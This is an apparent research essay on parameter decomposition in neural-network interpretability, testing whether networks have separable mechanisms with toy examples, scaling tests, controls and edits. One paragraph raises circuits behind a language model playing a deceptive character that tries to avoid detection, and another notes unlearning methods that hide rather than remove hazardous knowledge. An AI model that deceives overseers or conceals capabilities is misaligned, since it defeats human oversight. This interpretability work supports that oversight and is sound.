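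Ramsey and colleagues thought a network could not have a separate part for a single fact, and this looks like one. But two sentences constrain a decomposition very little. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that such a decomposition is arbitrary in every direction that the chosen inputs don't use, so removing its parts can have unpredictable effects on other text. Christensen and Smith also trained the decomposition to give the right output with the importances themselves as masks, a requirement that Bushnaq and colleagues consider too easy to satisfy.

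Targeted decomposition, which Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced in July 2026, deals with the problem of the unused directions by training on two streams of text. On the target text, a few subcomponents must reproduce the output while an adversary removes the others and the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays intact, so it can hold everything that isn't needed for the target text.

Decomposing the four-layer model for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. An average of 90 were active at a time, and the divergence from the original output under attack was 0.45. With only these subcomponents, the model still predicted CSS fairly well, but its predictions for English and other programming languages collapsed.

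They also decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embedding, using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers nearly always complete these with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased its completion but barely changed the model's predictions on other text. Swapping the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They had not trained the decomposition to allow such swaps, so this is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction.

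However, a small number of subcomponents doesn't mean there are few mechanisms. In the four-layer model, targeted decomposition needed 77 subcomponents for the same two prompts on which the full decomposition used 1,708. Mechanisms that are always used together on the target text can merge into one subcomponent. The remainder can also contain an undetected second mechanism that does the same job, and Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition.

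Targeted searches can still help explain why a full decomposition failed. If they succeed on one subject after another in the same network, a shortage of compute becomes a likely explanation. If they fail too, even with generous training on a narrow set of inputs, that explanation is much less plausible.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached much larger models by changing the test itself. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties each rank-one part to a feature in the network's activations. The part is switched on only when that feature is present. The parts for a matrix have to reproduce that matrix's own output, which avoids passing every correction back through the rest of the network. The authors decomposed one matrix in each of three models and compared ASPD with VPD on the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores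 0.20:

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

VPD's failure on the two larger models, which have roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters, is hard to interpret because the search may have been inadequate for models of that size. Cao and colleagues trained VPD on 2 billion tokens, less than a sixth as many as in the main VPD run, and used a smaller importance function. They tried adjusting the minimality penalty automatically during training, but the scores stayed near chance.

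ASPD's better scores don't show that these models have separately removable parts, because ASPD doesn't penalize parts that can't be removed in arbitrary combinations, and its parts don't have to add up to the original weights. The number of active parts isn't evidence either, since the authors set it to an average of 32 per matrix. They later decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small this way, into 442,368 parts.

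A related method's odd-one-out score on Qwen-3-8B fell from 0.60 to 0.22 when a removal test was added. A defender of the no-parts reading could say that the readable parts were never separable. But the added test may equally have made the search too difficult for the amount of training used.

### A scaling test

Running the same decomposition with several budgets would help decide between such explanations. The budget includes the length of training, the size of the importance function and the number of adversarial steps. Researchers would plot the number of active subcomponents and the reconstruction error against compute, with separate curves for random masks and for an adversary of fixed strength. Because allowing more active subcomponents can lower the error, the clearest comparison is between runs tuned to finish with about the same number of them.

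Suppose three complete runs use 1, 4 and 16 units of compute and finish with errors of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The improvement halves each time, from 0.20 to 0.10. If that continues, the remaining improvements will be 0.05, 0.025 and so on, adding up to 0.10, so the error is heading for about 0.10. In general, if each improvement is the same fraction of the one before, errors of $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ lead to a floor of

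$$E_\infty=E_3-\frac{(E_2-E_3)^2}{(E_1-E_2)-(E_2-E_3)}$$

If the errors were instead 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40, the floor would be about 0.39, and the largest run would almost have reached it. Three runs are too few to be confident about the pattern, and the error might start falling again with 1,000 times the compute. Still, this second search probably wasn't short of compute, whereas the first clearly was.

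The number of subcomponents should vary as well, because a larger set may need longer training before it does any better. The main outcomes would be:

| What happens as the budget grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Longer training lowers the error at the same active count | Too little compute |
| Extra subcomponents come into use and the error falls, even under attack | Too little capacity |
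| The error stays high whatever the training length and number of subcomponents | Neither shortage |

If the floor stayed high over a wide range of budgets, too small a search would no longer explain it. But the network could still have separate parts. The floor could be high because the penalties favour the wrong parts, or because the mechanisms are separate but nearly all in use at once.

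## Mechanisms that are not sparse, and networks with no separate mechanisms

In his interview with Sharkey, Filan worried that APD would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as a single mechanism. They have different jobs, but both are at work whenever the car is moving, and describing them together is no more complex than describing them separately.

Mechanisms are separate if each has its own job, and sparse if the network needs each one for only a small share of inputs. Parameter decomposition identifies mechanisms by the inputs for which the network doesn't need them, so it can miss a separate mechanism that the network needs for every input.

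Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the function is getting from A to B and the driver ignores speed, removing the speedometer changes very little. Filan suggested that more varied inputs would help, such as running the car on a treadmill, where the speedometer matters and the steering wheel doesn't. Sharkey agreed that finding all the mechanisms requires looking at all the cases that might distinguish them.

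The same problem arises in a very small network. Suppose the weights between two input units and two output units are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first output is twice the first input, the second output is three times the second input, and nothing connects the two. If neither input is ever zero, both circuits are always in use. The natural split has one weight in each part, but here is another:

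$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits have two rank-one parts, and nearly every input needs both parts, so VPD's penalties don't favor the natural split. A person could still tell the splits apart by checking which outputs are damaged when a part is removed. Removing the weight of 2 damages only the first output, while removing either part of the other split damages both. VPD doesn't use this information because it measures the damage to the output as a single number.

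### The doubt about circuits that matter most

A commenter on the announcement of VPD thought that this weakness might affect the circuits people most want to understand, such as those behind a language model playing a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught. The commenter guessed that these circuits might matter on one token in 10,000 during the model's original training, but much more often after later training, if they were what made the model dangerous.

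One of the paper's authors noted that VPD had found the pair of subcomponents for attending to the previous token, even though the pair is almost always in use. He conceded that many always-used circuits in one layer would be hard to separate. If the circuits were sometimes idle, he thought separating them would lower the training loss, so VPD should be able to do it in theory. He didn't know whether it could do so in practice for two circuits both used on a large share of tokens.

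The incentive to find the correct split disappears as the circuits approach being in use at every position. Suppose two rank-one circuits in the same matrix are each used independently at a fraction $f$ of positions. With the correct split, the average number of parts in use is $2f$. If each part mixes the two circuits, both parts are needed whenever either circuit is in use, so the average is $2\big(1-(1-f)^2\big)$, which also approaches 2 as $f$ approaches 1.

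| Each circuit in use at | Correct split | Mixed split | Saving from the correct split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of positions | 0.20 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 1% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |

At 90%, there is still a reasonable reward for getting the split right. At 99%, that reward might be too small to notice among the other errors in training. This supports both sides of the exchange, since circuits don't have to be rare for VPD to separate them, but they do have to be idle sometimes.

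The previous-token pair was a fairly easy test, because its two subcomponents are in different matrices and most of the other subcomponents in that layer are used on only a fraction of tokens. It doesn't show that VPD could separate two always-used circuits in one matrix. In the same layer's output matrix, one subcomponent is automatically labeled "fires universally on most tokens" and another is described as lacking a clear pattern. Each could be one general-purpose mechanism or a mixture of several, and the labels aren't enough to tell which.

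Other information could help choose between equally good decompositions. Cao and colleagues consider parameter decompositions non-unique without a further constraint, and their method, ASPD, uses the features in the network's activations as that constraint. In the matrix with weights 2 and 3, linking each part to one of the two inputs would pick out the natural split. But ASPD also allows only a few parts to be active at a time, so features that are always present could cause a similar problem.

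### When inputs come from every direction

The earlier two-by-two network had the weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=P+Q$$

where $P$ handled the input (1, 1) and $Q$ handled (1, −1). Now let the inputs point in any direction. $P$ reads the sum of the two inputs and $Q$ reads their difference, so $P$ is idle only when the inputs are exactly opposite and $Q$ only when they are exactly equal. An input chosen at random will practically never be either. The average number of parts in use rises from one to two.

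No other split does better, however many parts it has. Removing a part $\theta$ changes the output for an input $x$ by $\theta x$. If $\theta$ isn't all zeros, $\theta x$ is zero either only at $x = 0$ or only along a single line of inputs. So for almost every input, removing any one of the parts changes the output. The same argument works for a matrix of any size, as long as the inputs come from all directions and the network passes on the result unchanged.

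Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to the result. Suppose the output units now apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Splitting $W$ into its two rows then becomes useful, even though the inputs still come from every direction. Each row feeds one output unit, and that unit outputs zero for half of all input directions. For those inputs, removing the row doesn't change the unit's output.

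| Inputs | Output units | Split | Average parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) only | pass on the result | $P$ and $Q$ | 1 |
| All directions | pass on the result | any two rank-one parts | 2 |
| All directions | apply ReLU | the two rows | 1 |
| All directions | apply ReLU | $P$ and $Q$ | 1.6 |

The weights are the same in all four cases. Whether they contain sparse mechanisms depends on the inputs and on how the rest of the network uses the result.

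Sharkey used ReLU to argue that a useful network is unlikely to be completely dense. In the interview with Filan, he considered a three-layer network whose units are on for every input. Each layer would be a fixed linear transformation, and one matrix could replace all three. He said networks are interesting because they can transform different inputs differently. The argument is good for ReLU units but weaker for the S-shaped curves in Network A, which never become completely flat. A network of these units can treat different inputs differently even though every unit responds at least slightly to every change.

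The choice of inputs matters in language models too. An average position in ordinary text used 205 subcomponents of the four-layer model, while the decomposition that Vigouroux and Sharkey made for CSS used 90. But narrower inputs don't always make mechanisms easier to separate. Two mechanisms that every line of CSS needs may be idle on most other text. Someone who tested the model only on CSS could conclude that they were inseparable, when adding some English would have been enough to tell them apart.

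### A definition of genuine absence

Whether a network lacks separate mechanisms therefore has to be defined relative to a set of inputs and a tolerance for error. A network lacks them if its weights cannot be written as a sum of simple parts such that, on most of those inputs, most of the parts can be removed in any combination without exceeding the tolerance.

It is easiest to begin with the opposite. Let the parts $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$ add up to the network's weights $W$, and let $S(x)$ be the set of parts that must stay for input $x$. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as simple if it spans few matrices and has low rank. The network has separable sparse mechanisms if *there is* a choice of simple parts and sets $S(x)$, with at most $k$ parts in $S(x)$ on average, such that for all but a small share $\delta$ of inputs,

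$$D\Big(f(x;W),\;f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_c m_c\,\theta_c\big)\Big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every choice of masks } m$$

The masks must equal 1 for parts in $S(x)$ and can be anything from 0 to 1 for the rest. $D$ is the difference between the two outputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The limit $k$ has to be well below the total rank of the matrices, or any network would qualify.

Separate mechanisms are genuinely absent if, for *every* choice of simple parts and sets $S(x)$ that meets the limit $k$, more than a share $\delta$ of inputs have *some* choice of masks that raises the error above $\varepsilon$.

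A failed search does little to establish that a network has no separate mechanisms. Suppose a run of VPD ends with a decomposition that an adversary can break by finding a harmful choice of masks. This is enough to reject that decomposition, and testing a large sample of inputs gives a good estimate of how many are affected. But a network has no separate mechanisms only if every possible decomposition fails, and each failed run rules out just one. More runs cannot prove that no valid decomposition exists, although repeated failure by a method that works well on comparable networks can make this more likely.

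Success is also hard to establish, because separability requires a good output for every choice of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate this exactly, since the masks vary continuously in a very high-dimensional space. A long enough adversarial attack also ruins the output of their language model, so their decomposition doesn't prove that the model has separable mechanisms under the strict definition at any reasonable tolerance. It might do so under a definition that allowed only the removals someone would realistically make. Nobody has yet shown whether this model has separable mechanisms in the strict sense.

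For the network that just multiplies its input by $W$, the argument about $\theta x$ covers every possible decomposition, which a search can't do. It therefore proves that the network has no sparse mechanisms when inputs come from all directions and no error is allowed.

Even there, the result depends on the tolerance. If the error may be up to 10% of the length of the output, we can remove $Q$ for about 19% of input directions and $P$ for about 2%, so the average number of parts needed falls from 2 to 1.79. Splitting $W$ into its columns gives an average of 1.87. $P$ and $Q$ now do slightly better, but mainly because $Q$ is small. If the tolerance is large enough, we can delete the whole network.

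Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a function to predict the level of accuracy at which each subcomponent starts to matter, instead of a nearly yes-or-no importance. Researchers could then plot the number of active subcomponents against the tolerance without having to defend a single cut-off. They would hope to see a low count over a wide range of tolerances in a network with separate sparse mechanisms. If the count rose steadily towards the total rank as the tolerance shrank, the case for separate parts would be weaker.

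### Decomposing Network A

Network A, built in 1990, judged sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish. Ramsey and colleagues presented it as having no separate part for any proposition, so it looks like an obvious negative control. It is also small enough that we can work out a good deal about it on paper.

If each layer connects fully to the next, 64 of the network's 73 weights and biases are in the first matrix, which feeds the hidden units, and 4 are in the second, which feeds the output unit. The first matrix has four rows and the second has one, so their ranks are at most 4 and 1. Five rank-one pieces, always in use, can therefore reproduce both matrices exactly. A decomposition simplifies the network only if it needs fewer than five pieces per proposition on average. The language model had 18,432 such pieces to start from, which left far more room for improvement.

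The input codes rule out sixteen separate parts almost immediately. As lists of digits, the codes satisfy

$$\text{Dogs have fleas}=\text{Dogs have legs}+\text{Dogs have fur}-\text{Dogs have fins}$$

Any rank-one part of the first matrix responds with a weighted sum of these digits, so its responses to the three propositions on the right determine its response to "Dogs have fleas" on the left. If it has zero response to those three, it has zero response to "Dogs have fleas" too. The sixteen codes span only six dimensions, and each is a combination of others in the same way, so no part of the first matrix can respond to only one of the sixteen original propositions.

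A part might still respond to other propositions without affecting the answer, if the hidden units it feeds are already close to 0 or 1. The parts could then be approximately separate, but not exactly separate unless there were perfect cancellation. Only "Fish have eggs", the proposition added for Network B, is exempt from the restriction, because its code includes digits that the other codes never use. So the lack of a part for each proposition may be due more to how the propositions were coded than to how networks store knowledge.

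The case is different for parts that correspond to functions. The simple rule that fits all sixteen answers depends on how many of three pairs of digits are switched on in the property code. The answer is true for dogs and cats when at least two pairs are on, and for fish when exactly one is on. A network with a single hidden unit can't apply this rule. Going from "have scales" to "have legs" switches on one more pair, which must change the answer from false to true for dogs and from true to false for fish, but a single unit would push both answers in the same direction.

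Two hidden units are enough. Let $m$ be 1 for dogs and cats and 0 for fish, let $f$ be 1 for fish and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the number of pairs switched on. With steep enough curves, the units can behave as follows:

$$\text{unit 1 is on when } 2m+s>3.5,\qquad \text{unit 2 is on when } 2f-s>0.5$$

The output is true if either unit is on. Unit 1 turns on for the seven true propositions about dogs and cats, unit 2 turns on for the three true ones about fish, and neither turns on for the six false ones. Each part contains all the input weights of one unit, and the biases are left in place. When a unit is off, scaling down its whole part by any amount, even to zero, leaves the unit off. This hand-built network gives the same sixteen answers as Network A, but it has two separate mechanisms and uses at most one at a time.

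So the task doesn't force a network to be integrated, and whether Network A is integrated depends on the weights it happened to learn. The paper gives hidden activations for only one input, "Dogs have fur", and none of the four units is close to fully on or off. This suggests that Network A is less tidy than the hand-built version, but one input isn't enough to be sure.

Nobody appears to have published a decomposition of Network A. The original weights would be hard to recover, because the paper's figure shows the first-layer weights for only one of the four hidden units. But retraining the network would take almost no time, and one could train a thousand copies from different random starts.

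This is also one of the few cases where the checks could be nearly exhaustive. Ten subcomponents give 1,024 combinations of complete removals, so testing them all on all sixteen propositions takes 16,384 runs of a 21-unit network. Partial removals would need a grid of intermediate values. A search for decompositions could start from thousands of random points. If even the best decomposition needed about five subcomponents for every proposition, that would be decent evidence that the network had no separable sparse mechanisms on those inputs. If a decomposition recovered something like the two rules, the standard illustration of holistic storage would have separate parts for its functions.

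Sixteen inputs are very few, however. Only 24 of the 64 independent directions in the first matrix's weights affect any of the sixteen answers, so parts can differ in the other 40 without changing any of those answers. Only five other combinations of the same animals and properties are available for checking that a decomposition isn't a lookup table. Until someone runs the test, Network A is only a candidate for a negative control, because it isn't known to lack separate mechanisms.

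### Untrained, shuffled and memorising networks

No published parameter decomposition seems to cover untrained networks, networks with shuffled weights, or networks that have only memorised their training data. The "initialisation" baseline in the VPD paper's comparison of repeated runs is an untrained *decomposition* of the trained language model. The nearest thing to a negative control is the identity matrix in two of the SPD toy networks. SPD correctly left it whole, but both networks have separate mechanisms elsewhere.

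Research with other methods shows why the gap matters. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network that builds drug-like molecules, using probes, simple models that predict a property from a network's activations. As a control, it ran the same probes on an untrained copy, using 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.581 on the untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one. For molecular size and weight, they did marginally better on the untrained network. Only the trained network produced good molecules, so training had clearly changed what it could do, but the probes couldn't detect the change.

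Similarly, if an untrained network of the same design also needed only about 205 VPD subcomponents at each position, we could learn nothing from the low count about how networks organise what they learn.

We have some reason to expect a much higher count. The first matrix in each of the model's MLPs maps 768 numbers to 3,072 units. With random weights, ReLU units and inputs from every direction, about half of the units would be on at a time, so a split by units would need about 1,536 parts, twice the 768 rank-one pieces that always suffice. But real text repeats the same tokens constantly, so VPD might find parts that match common tokens even in random weights.

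*Break It Down* (2023) includes a control of this sort for a different kind of search. The study trained a mask that keeps some of a network's individual weights and deletes the others, to find subnetworks that carry out one part of a task. Earlier research had found that such masks have surprising properties even in random networks, so the study repeated the whole procedure on randomly initialised models. If the results were the same there, the subnetworks would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned. The same control would suit VPD, although VPD looks for parts that can share every weight.

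An untrained network may also have mechanisms. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can carry out structured tasks even when their internal weights are random. If a decomposition found parts in such a network, the network might actually use them.

If removing all the random layers hardly changes the output, VPD would indicate that almost nothing is needed. It would be better to compare each error with the error caused by removing everything.

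In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude tried to work out from a network's weights what the network had learned. One control reordered the hidden units and moved all their connections with them. This leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so a good decomposition should yield the same parts in a new order. It is a useful check on the method, but not a negative control. A negative control would shuffle the individual weights within each matrix, which keeps their sizes but destroys whatever arrangement training had produced.

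A network that has memorised random answers is harder to classify. It has no general rules to learn, so it might store its answers without separate parts, but unrelated items could also be the easiest to store separately. McClelland and Rumelhart's eight-unit module only memorised two patterns, and each had its own removable trace. Researchers could learn most from such networks by varying the number of items. With few items, a decomposition might find a part for each. With more, the parts might start to interfere with one another until researchers could no longer remove any of them cleanly. That point would show how much the network can store before separate parts disappear.

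## Which observations would favour an integrated system

If VPD fails on a network, how much more likely is it that the network is an integrated system? That depends on how often VPD would fail on integrated networks, compared with networks that have separate mechanisms. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{integrated}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{separate}\mid\text{failure})}=\frac{P(\text{integrated})}{P(\text{separate})}\times\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{integrated})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{separate})}$$

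As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network is equally likely to be integrated or to have separate mechanisms, and VPD fails on 95% of integrated networks. If it also fails on 80% of networks with separate mechanisms, the ratio of the two failure rates is about 1.19, and a failure raises the probability of integration only from 50% to 54%. If positive controls show that VPD fails on just 10% of networks with separate mechanisms, the ratio is 9.5, and the same failure raises the probability to 90%.

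The result also depends on the starting probability. Even with the good controls, someone who gave integration a 10% chance beforehand would end up at about 51%. A starting probability below 50% seems reasonable for a small language model, since VPD could roughly describe one with 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents active at a typical position.

The figure of 10% also applies only to mechanisms like those in the controls. If the planted mechanisms were idle most of the time, they don't show how often VPD fails on mechanisms that are nearly always in use. Suppose integration has a starting probability of 50%, separate mechanisms that are often idle have 40%, and separate mechanisms that are always in use have 10%. If VPD fails on them 95%, 10% and 90% of the time, a failure raises the probability of integration to

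$$\frac{0.475}{0.475+0.040+0.090}\approx 79\%$$

and the probability of mechanisms that are always in use rises from 10% to 15%. To go further, researchers need observations that are more specific than "VPD failed".

### Counting active parts

If many components are active on every input, that could suggest an integrated system, but the number counted as active depends on the threshold researchers set, the error they tolerate, and the size and total number of components.

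VPD's figure of 205 counts every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero equally, even though Bushnaq and colleagues could drop those below 0.1 with almost no further loss of accuracy. The size of the parts is as arbitrary as the cutoff at zero. If the 205 subcomponents came in groups of five that always worked together, one could equally well report 41 active components.

A study of ordinary neurons shows how much the total matters. (A neuron here is one of the hidden units in an MLP.) inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open language models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each token, the study kept a model's most strongly activated neurons, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest share that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%. The number of neurons needed went up with size in all four families of conventional models:

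| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest does, 21.5% compared with 37.9%. The number of neurons needed would make it look twenty times as integrated, but it has 36 times as many neurons in total.

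The active share is the better measure, because integration is a claim about how much of the network takes part in each computation. But the share has to be calculated from a total that the method can't inflate. For neurons, the network's design fixes the total. For VPD, the 18,432 rank-one pieces are a safer total than the subcomponents in use, and dividing by them gives an active share of 1.1% instead of 2.1%.

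The trend in the share of neurons needed as networks grow is more informative than the share in any one network. A larger network with separate mechanisms can learn thousands of extra facts that a sentence about Paris doesn't need, so the share should fall. In an integrated network, the share should stay about level because whatever the network adds takes part in everything. Gemma 3 lies between these extremes. If the number of neurons needed had stayed at 14,000, the share would have dropped to about 1%. Instead, each doubling of the total raised the number needed by about 79% on average, and a rise of 100% would have kept the share level.

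That slow decline is only weak evidence for integration. Larger models also predict text better, possibly by using more mechanisms on each token. The test also favours low shares in one respect, since it removes all the weak neurons at once and no other combinations. The lookup table for the two-by-two matrix passed a test of that kind.

The share also depends on the counting rule. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and the loss rose by 2.9%. But they left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculated that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all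 the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

An error of 2.9% is not obviously small. In the four-layer model that VPD decomposed, it would raise the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79. That is between the loss of the version that recovered 82% of the training compute and the loss of the one that recovered 27%.

Even if the share stayed high in every network and under every reasonable rule, the networks might not be integrated. Each could have a hundred independent mechanisms that all work on every input, like the two circuits with weights 2 and 3. To rule that out, researchers have to look at how the active parts affect one another.

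### Whether the effects add up

If two parts work independently, removing both should do as much damage as removing each one separately, added together. Let $E(A)$ be the change in the output when part $A$ is removed, and let $E(A,B)$ be the change when both are. Their interaction is

$$I(A,B)=E(A,B)-E(A)-E(B)$$

The interaction is zero for the circuits with weights 2 and 3, but far from zero for a network that multiplies two numbers, each supplied by a different part. If the numbers are 4 and 5, the output is 20, and removing either part or both reduces it to 0. The separate losses add up to 40, but the joint loss is only 20.

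The answer can depend on the scale, as a bracket experiment in the VPD paper shows. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowers the probability of ">" after "< u , v" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing a different one alone lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

| Measure | First removed | Second removed | Expected if independent | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
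| Odds divided by | 6.4 | 3.8 | 24 | 25 |

The two subcomponents look almost perfectly independent when their effects are measured in odds. Odds are the better scale here because a language model adds up the evidence for each token and then exponentiates the total, so separate contributions should multiply the odds. When the effects are measured in probability, the subcomponents seem to interact strongly, and the expected fall is larger than the starting probability.

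This is only one pair, from an example the researchers chose to study. Some interaction is also normal in a network with separate mechanisms. If a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent work as a pair, removing one does little further damage once the other is gone. If two mechanisms instead back each other up, removing either one alone is harmless, but removing both does damage.

Integration would require interactions nearly everywhere in the network. The 205 active subcomponents form 20,910 pairs. If the network has separate mechanisms, most strong interactions should fall within small groups of subcomponents that serve the same function, whereas in an integrated network they should also be common between seemingly unrelated subcomponents, such as one for closing brackets and one for female names. Testing pairs isn't quite enough, because larger sets can interact when pairs do not, and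 adversarial ablation has found very harmful combinations in this model.

### How densely the active parts interact

Removing every pair on many texts would be expensive. Bushnaq and colleagues tried a cheaper measure on the subcomponents of the first matrix in each MLP, which feeds the neurons. It multiplies the overlap in the neurons that two subcomponents write to by the overlap in when they are in use:

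$$I_{c,c'}=\frac{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|\,|U_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i U_{i,c}^2}\times\frac{\sum_n |s_{n,c}|\,|s_{n,c'}|}{\sum_n s_{n,c}^2}$$

Here $U_{i,c}$ is how strongly subcomponent $c$ writes to neuron $i$, and $s_{n,c}$ is its activation at text position $n$ multiplied by its causal importance there. Suppose subcomponent A writes equally to neurons 1 and 2, and subcomponent B writes equally to neurons 2 and 3. The first fraction is 1/2. If B is in use, at the same strength as A, on a fifth of the positions where A is in use, the second fraction is 1/5 and the interaction is 0.1. A subcomponent's interaction with itself is always 1.

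Most of the interaction values between subcomponents in layer 0 were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that the clustering method had grouped together. Others came from a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly all the rest. One would expect roughly this pattern from separate mechanisms plus some general-purpose machinery.

Layer 1 had particularly many interactions but the fewest active subcomponents of any layer. Judged by its number of active subcomponents, it would be the least integrated layer, but judged by its interactions, it may be the most. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the decomposition of that layer, so even dense interaction might be an artifact of how the decomposition was found.

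The VPD paper also gives a reason to expect few interactions between unrelated circuits. If the same MLP looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and does arithmetic with the months of the year, any interaction between the two could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage it. The paper points out that VPD discourages interaction as well, because it is hard for many subcomponents to be removable if many of them interact. A high interaction value therefore deserves more weight than a low one, which may partly reflect how VPD chooses its parts.

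The measure is crude, as they stress. It ignores how much an interaction changes the model's output, so it can't replace removal tests. It would be most useful for deciding which of the thousands of pairs to test.

### Unstable parts and gradual damage

If VPD finds different parts with each random seed, that is only weak evidence of an integrated system. VPD would probably divide a network with no natural divisions differently on each run, but runs can also disagree because the search got stuck on a poor solution or because the network has several equally good decompositions.

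The way errors build up is a little more useful. Suppose researchers remove parts one at a time, starting with the least important. In a network with separate, sparse mechanisms, the error on a given input should stay low until they remove a part required for that input, and then jump. In an integrated network, each removal should increase the error somewhat, starting with the first.

Averages can hide this difference. Suppose a model fails abruptly on a text when it loses any part needed for that text, and the number of parts needed varies evenly from 100 to 300 across texts. The average error will then rise in a straight line as the number of remaining parts falls from 300 to 100, even though the error on each text jumps all at once. The gradual rise in the decomposed language model's loss could have the same cause, so the test has to use individual inputs.

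The test also has to remove subcomponents in several different orders, since the prediction of "her" seemed to need only six subcomponents until an adversary raised the number to 150. Even a smooth rise in error on every input wouldn't distinguish an integrated network from one with many separate mechanisms that each contribute a little to every answer.

### Changing one part and nothing else

In an integrated system, changing one part's function would always disturb the others. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make an isolated change by having the language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face (":o").

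They couldn't simply make "o" more likely after every colon, because colons have many other uses. But the second matrix of the layer-2 MLP has at least six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly active elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. The researchers picked one of the six, kept the direction it reads from, and replaced the direction it writes to:

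$$W'=W-\left(\vec U+\alpha\frac{\vec u_o}{\lVert\vec u_o\rVert}\right)\vec V^\top$$

Subtracting $\vec U\vec V^\top$ removes the old subcomponent. The other term adds a new one that reads from the same direction but writes with strength $\alpha$ along $\vec u_o$, the direction that makes the token "o" more likely. This term has a minus sign to cancel the subcomponent's negative activation on emoticons.

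The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon, but it had side effects. The researchers measured these by how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on text from the whole dataset where the subcomponent wasn't important.

For comparison, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard way to retrain a model with little compute by adding a small trained matrix to one of its weight matrices. They applied it to the same matrix and trained it to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing the surrounding predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons, but not in the dataset as a whole. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects in both.

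The edit still counts against the idea that no part of this model can be altered alone. But it is a single case, and the researchers admit that they cherry-picked it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried. They think some of the side effects may come from how another layer, between the edited matrix and the output, responds to the new signal.

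LoRA made a cleaner change without using a decomposition, and the matrix it added was not one of the network's original parts. So a clean edit shows that a behaviour can be changed separately, but not that the edited subcomponent is the network's own unit for it. The decomposition did let the researchers work out what to change by reading the subcomponent, without training on examples of the new behaviour.

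LoRA could also test for integration without relying on VPD. Researchers could pick a hundred unrelated behaviours at random and train a small change to each, with a strong penalty for side effects. If every change that worked also disrupted unrelated text, even with plenty of training examples, that would be evidence of integration that couldn't be attributed to a bad decomposition. The network would be hard to describe as integrated if most of the changes worked without disrupting unrelated text, even if VPD had failed on it completely.

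The test is harder to apply to stored facts, because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anyone who claims to have removed one fact and left the rest intact should therefore check that the fact can't be recovered.

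### What single neurons do

The case for holistic storage has often relied on the premise that a network's units have no individual meaning. If nobody can say what any unit does without describing the whole network, it is natural to conclude that the network is integrated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) cites Smolensky (1986) for the idea that the concepts a network uses need not line up with its neurons.

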